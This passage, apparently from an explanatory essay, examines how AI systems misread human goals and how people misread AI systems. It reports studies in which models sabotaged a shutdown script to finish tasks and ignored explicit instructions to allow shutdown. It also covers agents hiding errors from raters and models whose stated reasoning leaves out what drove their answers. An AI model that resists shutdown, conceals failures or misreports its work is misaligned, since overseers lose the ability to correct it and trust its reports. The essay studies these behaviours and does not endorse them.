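With the false belief included, the estimate peaks at the second visit and then falls back towards 50%. Someone who preferred B but knew that A was open would still choose A about one time in eight, so always choosing B increasingly suggests that the person thinks they have no choice. This assumes a fixed $\beta$. An AI that also had to estimate $\beta$ might attribute the unbroken record to a very strong preference. The fall also depends on the belief persisting. If the AI assumed a fresh 20% chance of the mistake at every visit, the estimate would be 97%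 after three visits, because it would take three separate mistakes to explain them.

More data can strengthen a misreading or correct it, depending on whether the true explanation is among those the observer considers. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) describes a simple case in which a box labelled as candy contains a pencil. A reasoner that can't represent a false belief has to assume that a newcomer also knows what is inside, so it predicts that the newcomer will guess "pencil". Three-year-old children tend to make the same prediction.

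### What behaviour alone cannot reveal

The AI could correct its mistake about the cafés by watching the person in other situations, such as when they walk past A's open door and look surprised. Other ambiguities remain however long it watches. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes, and turns those wants into behaviour, which is all an observer sees.

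For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. One can prove this by choosing a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the person wants. Someone who always goes to B may want B and be good at getting it. They may instead want to avoid B but always choose the worst action for doing so, or want nothing and walk there by habit. All three explanations fit equally well, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

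Scientists often break such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and found that this doesn't help because the absurd pairs are among the simplest. Each one can be built from the behaviour with a few extra instructions. Reversing both the wants and the planner gives a pair about as simple as the original. A realistic account of a person, by contrast, has to include details such as how much an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine.

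Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. The theorem that behaviour rules out no reward function needs almost no assumptions. The results about simplicity require a "reasonable" programming language, a term nobody has defined precisely, and the claim that realistic accounts are complex is a conjecture with qualitative support. People judge each other's goals every day and often agree, so the argument doesn't show that goals are unknowable. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how sensibly they pursue it, and that these assumptions don't come from observing behaviour. An AI system would need similar assumptions, and one candidate is that people seldom work systematically against their own wishes.

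### How accurate does the model have to be?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers reward functions from behaviour. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which errors in the choice model it can tolerate. They assumed unlimited data, so any remaining error must come from the model.

The noisy-choice model did fairly well. It still identifies the best action if the person takes every action some of the time and the best one most often. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a wrong $\beta$ amounts to multiplying every reward by a constant, which leaves even the full ranking of options unchanged. In the café example, setting $\beta$ to 1 instead of 2 would slow the AI down but wouldn't change which café it favoured. By contrast, a model that assumes people always choose perfectly tolerates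 no error.

With any of the standard models, an AI can misjudge a person's goals if it assumes the wrong discount rate (how much less the person values a reward for each step they must wait) or is wrong about what actions lead to. The AI makes the second mistake in the café example, where it assumes the person expects coffee at A, but the person expects a locked door.

These results don't distinguish small errors from large ones, so *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between the true and inferred reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, the two rank every course of action identically. If the assumed discount rate or effects of actions are even slightly wrong, no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5, and at 0.5 the two functions are almost unrelated.

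A made-up example shows how a tiny error in the model of a person can matter. Suppose someone gains 900 points for entering a shop and loses 1,000 for leaving it one step later. If they multiply rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay, the visit is worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so these points never affect what they do. If they multiply by 0.91, the visit is worth 900 − 910 = −10, which could outweigh everything else they care about. An observer who assumes 0.9 expects such rewards and losses to have no effect on anyone's behaviour, and so can't rule them out by watching what people do.

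Few people have preferences like that, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out such reward functions might remove some of their negative results. But it is hard to rule them out without also excluding what the person really wants.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They too proved a worst case. When actions vary continuously, there is always a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose reward function the observer gets badly wrong. However, this person has to be biased at precisely the actions the observer happened to record, which is unlikely in practice. They also proved that under a condition called strong log-concavity, the average error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Roughly, this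 means that as someone values a thing more, an action that has become less attractive to them doesn't become attractive again.

Experiments with small grid mazes and a spacecraft-landing game tested how errors in a model of a person affect the estimate of their goals. In some runs, simulated people underestimated the role of chance or were too impatient. In another, ten real people played the landing game and tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The estimate of where the players were trying to land improved steadily as the model of them came closer to their actual behavior.

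Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues' proof assumes a single reward function that fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that nobody has established how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where log-concavity fails. They also measure error by the distance between reward parameters, but two reward functions with similar parameters can rank every option in opposite order. The two sets of results are compatible because Skalse and Abate show what an observer can't guarantee across all possible reward functions, while Hong and colleagues show what tends to happen with a few plausible biases. The experiments give AI developers a good reason to improve their systems' models of people, but they don't rule out large errors from a bias that nobody thought to test.

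The café error is large. The AI thinks that a person who prefers A will go to B 12% of the time, but this person goes there every time. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared mistakes of this size with the effects of irrationality itself. In random decision problems and a driving simulation, wrongly assuming noisy rationality hurt inference much more than the differences between types of irrationality did when the observer knew the type. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because they haven't looked far enough ahead to notice a larger one. An observer who knows this learns little about how they value the larger reward, but one who assumes noisy rationality concludes that they don't value it much more than the nearby one.

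More data reduces some errors but not all. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026), an observer watched a simulated learner find out which of four options gave the highest reward over 2,000 rounds. A wrong assumption about the learner's initial uncertainty caused large errors early on, which generally shrank as observations accumulated, but assuming the wrong choice rule still left an error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a wrong choice model still yields a well-defined reward function, so the output may give no warning that this function isn't the person's own.

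### Raters who see only part of what happened

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of training language models. Raters compare two examples of an AI system's behaviour and pick the better one. The method assumes that they choose by the noisy-choice formula and that they saw everything relevant. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what the method rewards when raters did not see everything relevant.

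In one example, an agent has to install graphics software, and the rater sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages during the installation. If the installation then fails, the log shows no error, and the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or skipped the installation. Suppose the rater scores a visible error at −5, a hidden failure at −6 and a skipped installation at 0. A rater who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure scores this log at −0.6, far better than a log with a visible error. The agent therefore scores better by hiding the error unless the rater puts that chance above five in six.

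Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the agent gets a better rating by making the rater overestimate its work. "Deceptive" describes the effect on the rater, and the proof doesn't require the agent to intend it. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the agent sacrifices real value to keep the rater from underestimating its work. It might fill the log with details the user doesn't want, like a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving how hard they worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. If what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and training produces behaviour that gets the best possible ratings but isn't actually the best, that behaviour must show at least one of these failures.

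As in the café example, the error comes from a false belief. The rater approves of what they think happened, but the training method credits their approval to what did happen. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes crediting it to the believed event instead. The paper cites an early experiment in which raters watched a video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developers had known what those raters thought they saw, they could have treated the approval as evidence in favour of grasping.

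In small simulations, Lang and colleagues gave the training method a correct account of what the rater saw and believed. It found the best behaviour in three of four cases, whereas the standard method found it in none. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings didn't contain enough information to determine which behaviour was best. For instance, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of ratings can show how the user feels about the suppression itself. They also proved that when no such ambiguity remains, small errors in the account of the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the result. That is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's findings, but developers would first need a nearly correct account. Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models might help supply a workable substitute, but they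 have not yet tested the idea.

### Inferring beliefs and goals together

The obvious remedy for the café misreading is to infer what the person believes along with what they want:

$$P(g, b \mid a_1, \ldots, a_n) \propto P(g)\,P(b)\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(a_t \mid g, b)$$

where $b$ is a lasting belief, held independently of the goal, and $a_t$ is the action on occasion $t$. The 79% came from this formula. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, added temptation as well. Their simulated diner sometimes sets out for a vegetarian café and gives in to a doughnut shop on the way. In one set of three trips, the diner ended up with doughnuts twice and at the café once. A model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts, while theirs gave 59% to the vegetarian café.

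Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% also thought the diner preferred the café. With a margin of 7 points either way, that is hardly distinguishable from an even split, so the agreement is weak evidence. People's written explanations in another experiment are more persuasive. When a diner took a roundabout route past a closed noodle shop, people often explained that the diner hadn't known it was closed, which was also among the model's best-rated explanations.

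What a person could see may change what their behaviour suggests about their goals. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), someone walks past a Chinese and a Mexican restaurant, reaches a point where they can see whether a Japanese one is open, and turns back to eat Chinese. This suggests that the Japanese restaurant was their first choice if it is closed, but that they had no strong preference if it is open.

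Tests of goal inference can fail to show whether a system handles beliefs. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) compared a full model with one that lacked a component for beliefs. Both models predicted goals about equally well, because the simulated people believed at most 5 of 24 places to be closed. But the reduced model couldn't predict what someone would do if they thought a particular place was closed. A system like that could score well on average and still make the café mistake every time.

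An observer's model may also leave out factors other than beliefs. If Alice and Bob share several dishes, a standard model infers that each wanted to try them all. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) adds the possibility that they share because they are close. Since no one can list every such factor in advance, *AutoToM* (2025) has the system propose its own model of the person and adjust it during inference. Language models can also supply the model of how a person chooses. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a person see a construction from different sides. A language model predicts what the person would do under each possible goal, and the robot compares these predictions with what the person did.

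As the café table shows, considering more explanations keeps the AI from false certainty, but after twenty visits it knows almost nothing about which café the person prefers. If it also allowed for every conceivable planner, it would face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. Evans and colleagues avoided that problem by considering only a few kinds of bias and excluding people who work against themselves, which is the kind of assumption the theorem shows is necessary.

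### Evidence other than choices

The AI would learn more from a single remark, such as "Shame about A closing", than from twenty visits. Current systems may also be better at using remarks than at reading behaviour. *MindPower* (2025) tested models that process images and text on recognising false beliefs and unstated goals. Some open models improved markedly when the scene included dialogue, at times beating people, but the models did less well when they had to infer the same things from what they saw. A later section covers whether to ask for such a remark, act or defer.

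*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) suggests watching people perform tasks whose goals the observer already knows, to learn how their behaviour relates to their goals. If someone who has agreed to collect an order from A goes to B instead, the observer learns that the person has a false belief. This avoids the impossibility result by adding information that ordinary behaviour lacks, but it works only if people act in much the same way when pursuing their own goals. *RLHS* (2025) shows raters a simulation of how the AI's advice would turn out before they rate it, so that their approval depends less on their own forecast.

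Designers can also build a system that starts out unsure what the person wants. In an assistance game, a person and an AI system work towards the person's objective, which only the person knows at first. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant this way to help people build structures in the game Minecraft, and people rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. But it still needed an accurate model of how people behave. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what the assistant learns from an action depends on the whole strategy it assumes the person is following. An assistant that started out unsure which café the person preferred, but assumed that everyone knew A was open, would reach the same 99.75%.

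*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) describes a game in which an AI knows something about the situation that a person doesn't, and the person knows what she values but the AI doesn't. In each round, the AI either acts or asks, and the person privately decides whether to trust it or step in. The AI sees her decision only if it asks. If it simply acts, it learns nothing from her decision about what she values, however many rounds they play.

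## Why do people misread what AI systems know, can do and have done?

A person judging an AI system is in much the same position as the AI that watched someone walk to café B. They see a few outputs and interpret them through a model of whatever produced them. For something that talks, the only model most people have is of another person, which works well when the speaker is a person. Someone who explains multivariable calculus can do single-variable calculus, someone who says "I'm sure" has usually checked, and someone who reports that a job is finished has at least attempted it, but these inferences may not hold for a language model.

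### Treating a fluent speaker as a human one

The communication researchers Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued in 2000 that people apply social rules to computers without thinking. They distinguished this habit from anthropomorphism, the sincere belief that a machine has human characteristics. In 2007 the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues proposed that people anthropomorphize more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind, when they want to understand what something will do, and when they want company. A chatbot that writes like a person, behaves unpredictably and is always available would encourage anthropomorphism in all three ways.

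People can attribute a mind to a system without misreading it. As with "intends", saying that an assistant "knows" a user's schedule is harmless if people use the word only to predict what the assistant will write. They go wrong when they also make predictions that hold only for human minds. A colleague who knows the schedule will still know it tomorrow and will point out a clash, but an assistant may not do either.

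Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, studied when users and AI assistants treat themselves or each other as having a mind. Researchers can't assign a personality to a real person, so language models played both roles in 23,400 conversations, and another model labelled the attributions in each message. For example, a user who asks "What do you think?" attributes a mind to the assistant. About 34% of the simulated users' messages attributed a mind to the assistant. Describing the user as anxious about attachment raised that share by 13.4 percentage points, and describing them as outgoing raised it by 12.1. Telling the assistant to be sycophantic made it attribute a mind to itself far more often, but hardly changed how often users attributed one to it.

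These results are shaky hypotheses about people. The overall share ranged from 17.8% to 52.9% depending on which model played the user, and the effect of attachment anxiety ranged from 1.6 to 24 points. The finding about sycophancy needs particular caution, because Yan and colleagues cite a parallel study in which an AI's attributes mattered much more to real people than to simulated ones. A real user can also write "What do you think?" without believing that the AI thinks. Yan and colleagues also review a 2026 study by Martina Mara and colleagues, which found that real people who know more about AI anthropomorphise a language model less.

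For *On the Same Page*, Liang and Banks (2025) asked 162 people to paste in part of a successful or unsuccessful exchange with ChatGPT and describe how they and the AI seemed to understand the situation alike or differently. The signs of shared understanding they described included ChatGPT knowing their acronyms, staying on the subject, approaching the problem as they would have, and producing a result they liked.

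These would be decent evidence between colleagues, but the coding agent that built infinite scroll instead of separate pages could have shown the first three, and a lucky guess can produce the fourth. Liang and Banks deliberately studied the feeling of being understood and didn't check whether ChatGPT had understood, so we can't tell from their survey how often the feeling is wrong.

### Generalising from one success

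An AI model can have one ability without another that usually accompanies it in people. For example, someone who can tell what another person believes can usually predict what that person will do. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which GPT-4 correctly answered about 90% of questions about people's mental states, but only about 50% of questions about what they would do next and 15% of questions that asked it to judge people's behaviour. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the example shows why its correct answers about mental states were poor evidence that it could predict or judge behaviour.

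Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them how a model had answered another, and asked for a new estimate. Most random pairs of questions left the estimate unchanged, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs likely to change it. They collected 18,972 predictions across 79 tasks, from law to logic puzzles.

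Some of the expectations were reasonable but wrong. People who saw a model answer an economics calculation correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong. It also solved a puzzle about football players swapping positions, then failed an almost identical one.

Better models can therefore produce worse results, at least in principle. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. People use the first for arithmetic and always get correct answers. They see the second do multivariable calculus, trust it with all their mathematics, and get wrong answers to the single-variable problems.

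To test whether this happens in practice, Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched their performance:

$$S_\alpha = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\,t\,b + \alpha(1-t)(1-b)\,\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\,t + \alpha(1-t)\,\right]}$$

Here $t$ is 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, $b$ is the probability people give to the model answering correctly, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs of questions. The number $\alpha$ sets how much more heavily wrong answers count than right ones. At $\alpha = 1$, which suits someone who uses a model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. At $\alpha = 99$, which suits someone who must be 99% sure, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best, 0.392.

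The paper concludes that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes are costly. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a gap of 0.013 on 500 sampled pairs, where the values of $b$ came from a program trained on the survey and not directly from people. At $\alpha = 99$, almost all the weight also falls on wrong answers, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of how many there are. The two scores therefore mean that people would give either model a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering the average question it gets wrong. GPT-4's mistakes surprise people about as much as Alpaca's do, but GPT-4 presumably makes far fewer of them. The survey is better evidence that people can't predict which questions a model will get wrong than that they are worse off with the stronger model.

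### Taking confident wording for knowledge

A language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next, and researchers can use these probabilities to calculate the model's confidence in its answer. Users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the model's confidence with people's confidence in its answers. They showed each of 301 participants 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right.

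In the first experiment, the models explained their answers in their usual way. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model's own probability was higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time. Readers' estimates were higher for the right answer about 59 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the models' probabilities contained a good deal of information about which answers to doubt, but little of it reached readers.

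Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions. This second finding is less secure, because the researchers chose questions that covered the range of model confidence fairly evenly, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right. A reader used to seeing a model answer easier questions would overestimate its accuracy on this set. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

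A second experiment varied the wording of the explanations, which began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure" and then gave long reasons, short reasons or none. Readers trusted an answer more when its explanation expressed more certainty. But they also trusted it more when the explanation was longer, and the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Length works as a sign of knowledge in people, who tend to run out of things to say about subjects they don't know, but a language model can write 115 words about a wrong answer as easily as about a right one.

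One remedy is to have the model say "I am not sure" when it assigns its answer a low probability. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings where the phrase happened to match the probability, and readers' estimates became noticeably more accurate. The readers' own answers to the questions did not improve, since knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell them the right one. They had only their own knowledge to fall back on, whereas someone at work could look the answer up.

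### Why a model's stated reasons can mislead

If tone is a poor guide, reading the chain of thought may help, but only if it includes what drove the answer. A common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, finds the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and checks whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

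*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, for example by saying that a Stanford professor favoured it. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by hint, from 79.4% for a stolen answer key to 53.9% for the professor's opinion and 35.5% for a claim that the model had chosen the hinted answer before.

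People who read only the final answer are much less likely to learn that a hint changed it than people who also read the reasoning. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, though final answers may leave out the hint simply because they usually present the case for a choice.

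The exact rates are uncertain. A second method of classifying the same cases gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Each question was also run only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed by chance, in which case the hint had no influence to acknowledge.

Even a complete chain of thought may not show which steps affected the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, describe a geometry problem on which a model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and later "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". To measure the effect of each remark, they had the model continue 50 times from each point in the text and counted how often it reached the same final answer. The first remark made no difference, but the second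 led the model to find a sign error and raised the probability of that answer from about 52% to 94%. Other language models, asked to identify the steps that mattered from the text alone, did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. The models under study were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

Du and colleagues also found that in one of these models, the share of responses where the right answer was likely throughout rose from 24% to 61% when extended reasoning was switched on. They infer that the model has effectively solved such problems before it starts writing. But each continuation includes all the reasoning still to come, so a high probability at the first step could equally mean that the model reliably works out the answer as it writes.

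People are poor at judging which steps in an AI model's written reasoning affect later ones. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 graduates the reasoning of two models on school mathematics problems and asked them which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would change a later one. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. When at least half of them agreed on an answer, it was right only 40% of the time.

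One of the problems asks how far James runs in a week. Most readers would probably say that the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depends on an earlier sentence giving the length of the sprints. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Removing the earlier mention of the length changed nothing, because the length was still in the original question. When the "Hmm" sentence was removed, the model started to plan what to find first. The test therefore measures what determines the next sentence, which isn't always what the final answer depends on. A reader would be right to say that the final answer depends on the sprints being 60 metres long.

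### Does reading the reasons help?

A reader might misunderstand a model's reasoning and still judge its answer more accurately after seeing that reasoning. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people eight questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. Each group had 25 participants, who had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. They earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

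| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found it helpful for understanding how the AI got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | n/a |
| The full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of it | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| A case for the answer, by another model | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Cases for and against, by another model | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

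In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full chain of thought accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, but almost the same number of wrong ones. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought persuade people whether or not the answer is right. People accepted more wrong answers when they saw the case for the answer, and fewer when they saw both sides, but each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so differences of 4 or 7 points could easily be chance.

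In the last column, the explanation that people most often found helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer came from DeepSeek V3, which hadn't produced the answer and only justified it afterwards. They found the actual chain of thought helpful least often. Readers seem to have preferred a clear account to a true one, as people also do when a colleague tidies up the story of how they solved a problem.

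Agreeing with the conclusion can have a similar effect. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave readers chains of thought that contained deliberate errors. Readers' trust was tied more closely to whether they agreed with the model's answer than to the quality of the reasoning. When a step was missing, readers could assume it was too obvious to state.

### Believing the system's report of its own work

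The experiments above concern answers to exam questions, but people read an agent's reports in much the same way. A program normally logs an event because it happened, but an agent writes "all tests pass" the same way it writes everything else, and the sentence is true only if the agent ran the tests and read the results. In the coding sessions Tang and colleagues studied, agents misreported their work in more than a fifth of the breakdowns.

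An agent's summary of its work can mislead even when it accurately describes what the agent did. Suppose the agent in the Downloads folder writes, "I removed the generated files and left your own documents alone." This is true by the agent's reading of "generated files", which includes exported reports. The user doesn't count exported reports as generated files, so they take the sentence as confirmation that the reports are safe. Because the agent wrote the summary with the same misreading that caused the deletion, the user can't detect the error from the summary, but could from a list of the deleted file names.

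Users can also lose track of what a system is set to do. The automation researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods documented this among airline pilots in the 1990s. The same input can mean different things in different autopilot modes, and the autopilot can change modes without a new command from the pilot, who then keeps acting as though the old mode were on. In 1992 an Air Inter flight crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode in which the entry meant a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute.

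Summer Yue's experience with her inbox looks similar. If compaction did remove her instruction to wait, nothing showed her that the agent was no longer limited to making suggestions. A cockpit displays the active mode, although pilots can miss it. An agent whose limits exist only as a sentence in its context window may have no such display.

### Underrating a system that is right

People also make the opposite error and reject correct answers. In the exam study by Palod and colleagues, participants rejected between 25% and 40% of the right answers, depending on what they saw. Some of that was reasonable caution, since half of all the answers were wrong and few participants could check them. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants also gave their own answers, which allowed a direct comparison with the model's. When participants overrode the model, they were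 right 33% of the time, and the model would have been right 39% of the time. The model was right on around 50% of all the questions, so people did tend to override it where it was weaker, but their own answers to those questions were slightly less accurate than the model's.

A single wrong answer can discourage people from relying on a model. Using the program trained on their survey, Vafa and colleagues estimated that people would revise their expectations 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a right one. Someone who sees a model fail an easy question about colours is likely to doubt it on advanced chemistry. That doubt would be reasonable about a chemist, but a language model might fail the colour question and be excellent at chemistry, and a person who gave up after the easy question would never find out.

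There is less evidence on whether people distrust a system that has correctly understood *them*. Some of the ChatGPT users surveyed by Liang and Banks doubted its answers, and some said that their personal context or emotions made their perspective different from the AI's. A person who believes this about AI in general might well dismiss an accurate reading of what they want, but the survey didn't check which readings were accurate. A user who dismissed an accurate reading would explain again what the system had already understood, which could make its answers less accurate. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* found that even harmless clarifications lowered accuracy somewhat.

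## How can one tell whether an AI system misunderstood or meant what it did?

Suppose the agent cleaning up the Downloads folder deletes the user's exported reports again, a week after the first time. It may still not know what "clean up" includes. It may wrongly believe that a backup exists. It may have found the backup folder empty but rationalized going ahead because stopping would have left the job unfinished. Or it may have a stable disposition, across many tasks and wordings, to finish jobs at the expense of whatever gets in the way. The reports are gone in all four cases, and the agent might give the same explanation in each.

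A clearer request would fix only the first of these. To find out which cause is at work, a developer can change one thing and see whether the behaviour changes with it:

| Cause | What should stop the deletions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear instruction | A request that says to keep the reports | Clearer wording, or a question first |
| False belief | Good evidence that no backup exists | Better information |
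| Biased reasoning | Only evidence too plain to argue away | Training, and a check that doesn't rely on the agent's own reasoning |
| Stable disposition | At most an order about this particular act, with similar behaviour elsewhere | Training, and limits on what the agent can do |

The causes can combine, and real cases are messier than the table. Two disputes from 2025 and 2026 show how far such tests get.

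### Models that disabled a shutdown script

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave language models simple maths problems. Partway through, the models received a notice that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the program that would have shut the computer down in 79 of the first 100 runs. Three OpenAI models sometimes did so even after Palisade told them to allow the shutdown. This looked to some people like a survival drive.

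Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected the instructions. In their version, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to fetch the problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that fetching the next one would shut the machine down, so the model couldn't both carry on as instructed and hand in its answers. They ran each version at least 1,000 times:

| Version | Gemini complied at once |
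|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that a notice may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| The shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after the shutdown wipes it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The test for compliance was strict. A model that paused to save its work or tried to submit early failed it, so Gemini's 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that it attacked the script in the other 93% of runs. The version that first reached 100% also told the model to keep fetching problems, because Gemini had sometimes stopped acting, apparently thinking this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement therefore came from explaining what compliance looked like. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure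 rate of up to about 0.3%.

With the same clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown in over 500 runs. Gemini's chain of thought also suggested confusion. In 89% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite the warning, its chain of thought raised the possibility that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle.

The last row is the best evidence against a survival drive, because a model with one should resist shutdown whether or not it has finished its maths. The DeepMind team concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better. They didn't rule out a mild preference for survival, but thought this test was too sensitive to wording to measure one.

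### Why clearer wording didn't settle the dispute

Palisade had meanwhile tried clearer wordings of its own. One gave allowing the shutdown priority over every other instruction, but OpenAI's models still often disabled the script. When the DeepMind team then tried Palisade's wordings in its own set-up, they worked less well than the team's wordings.

Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown to finish the task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. Models were also consistently less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and is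 supposed to outrank the user's message. The DeepMind explanation does not easily account for this result. If models resisted only because they couldn't tell which instruction took priority, moving the shutdown instruction to the system prompt should have made them more likely to obey it.

Palisade also found some evidence that looks more like self-preservation. When it warned models that they would never run again after the shutdown, all the models it tested resisted shutdown more. But Palisade thought the warning was unrealistic enough that models could recognise it as fiction, and the similar threat in the DeepMind test made no difference once the instructions were clear.

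A more general difficulty with changing an instruction to test for misunderstanding is that a sufficiently emphatic instruction can stop a behaviour whatever its cause. Gemini's rise from 84% to 100% could mean that it hadn't realised the shutdown took priority, or that it had understood the warning but still gave more weight to finishing. Similarly, if a teacher says before an exam that pens go down at the bell, a pupil who keeps writing until the teacher adds "and that matters more than finishing" probably understood the first time.

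Some critics think the DeepMind explanation is worrying even if true, because an AI system doesn't need to value its survival to resist shutdown. It only needs a task it can't finish while switched off, which nearly every task is. Safety researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that a few intermediate steps, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources, help with almost any goal. Developers can explicitly forbid shutdown resistance, but they can't list every other unwanted step that would help an agent finish its work.

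Defenders of the milder reading reply that it is encouraging if models follow limits written in plain words. A developer could add a general rule, such as never doing anything that the people in charge would forbid if they fully understood it. A model that obeys such a rule is much easier to manage than one that carries its own goal from one conversation to the next. This argument depends on whether a general rule works in cases it doesn't mention. The DeepMind instructions mentioned shutdown explicitly, so a score of 100% with them doesn't show whether a general rule would work.

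### Anthropic's first diagnosis, and its second

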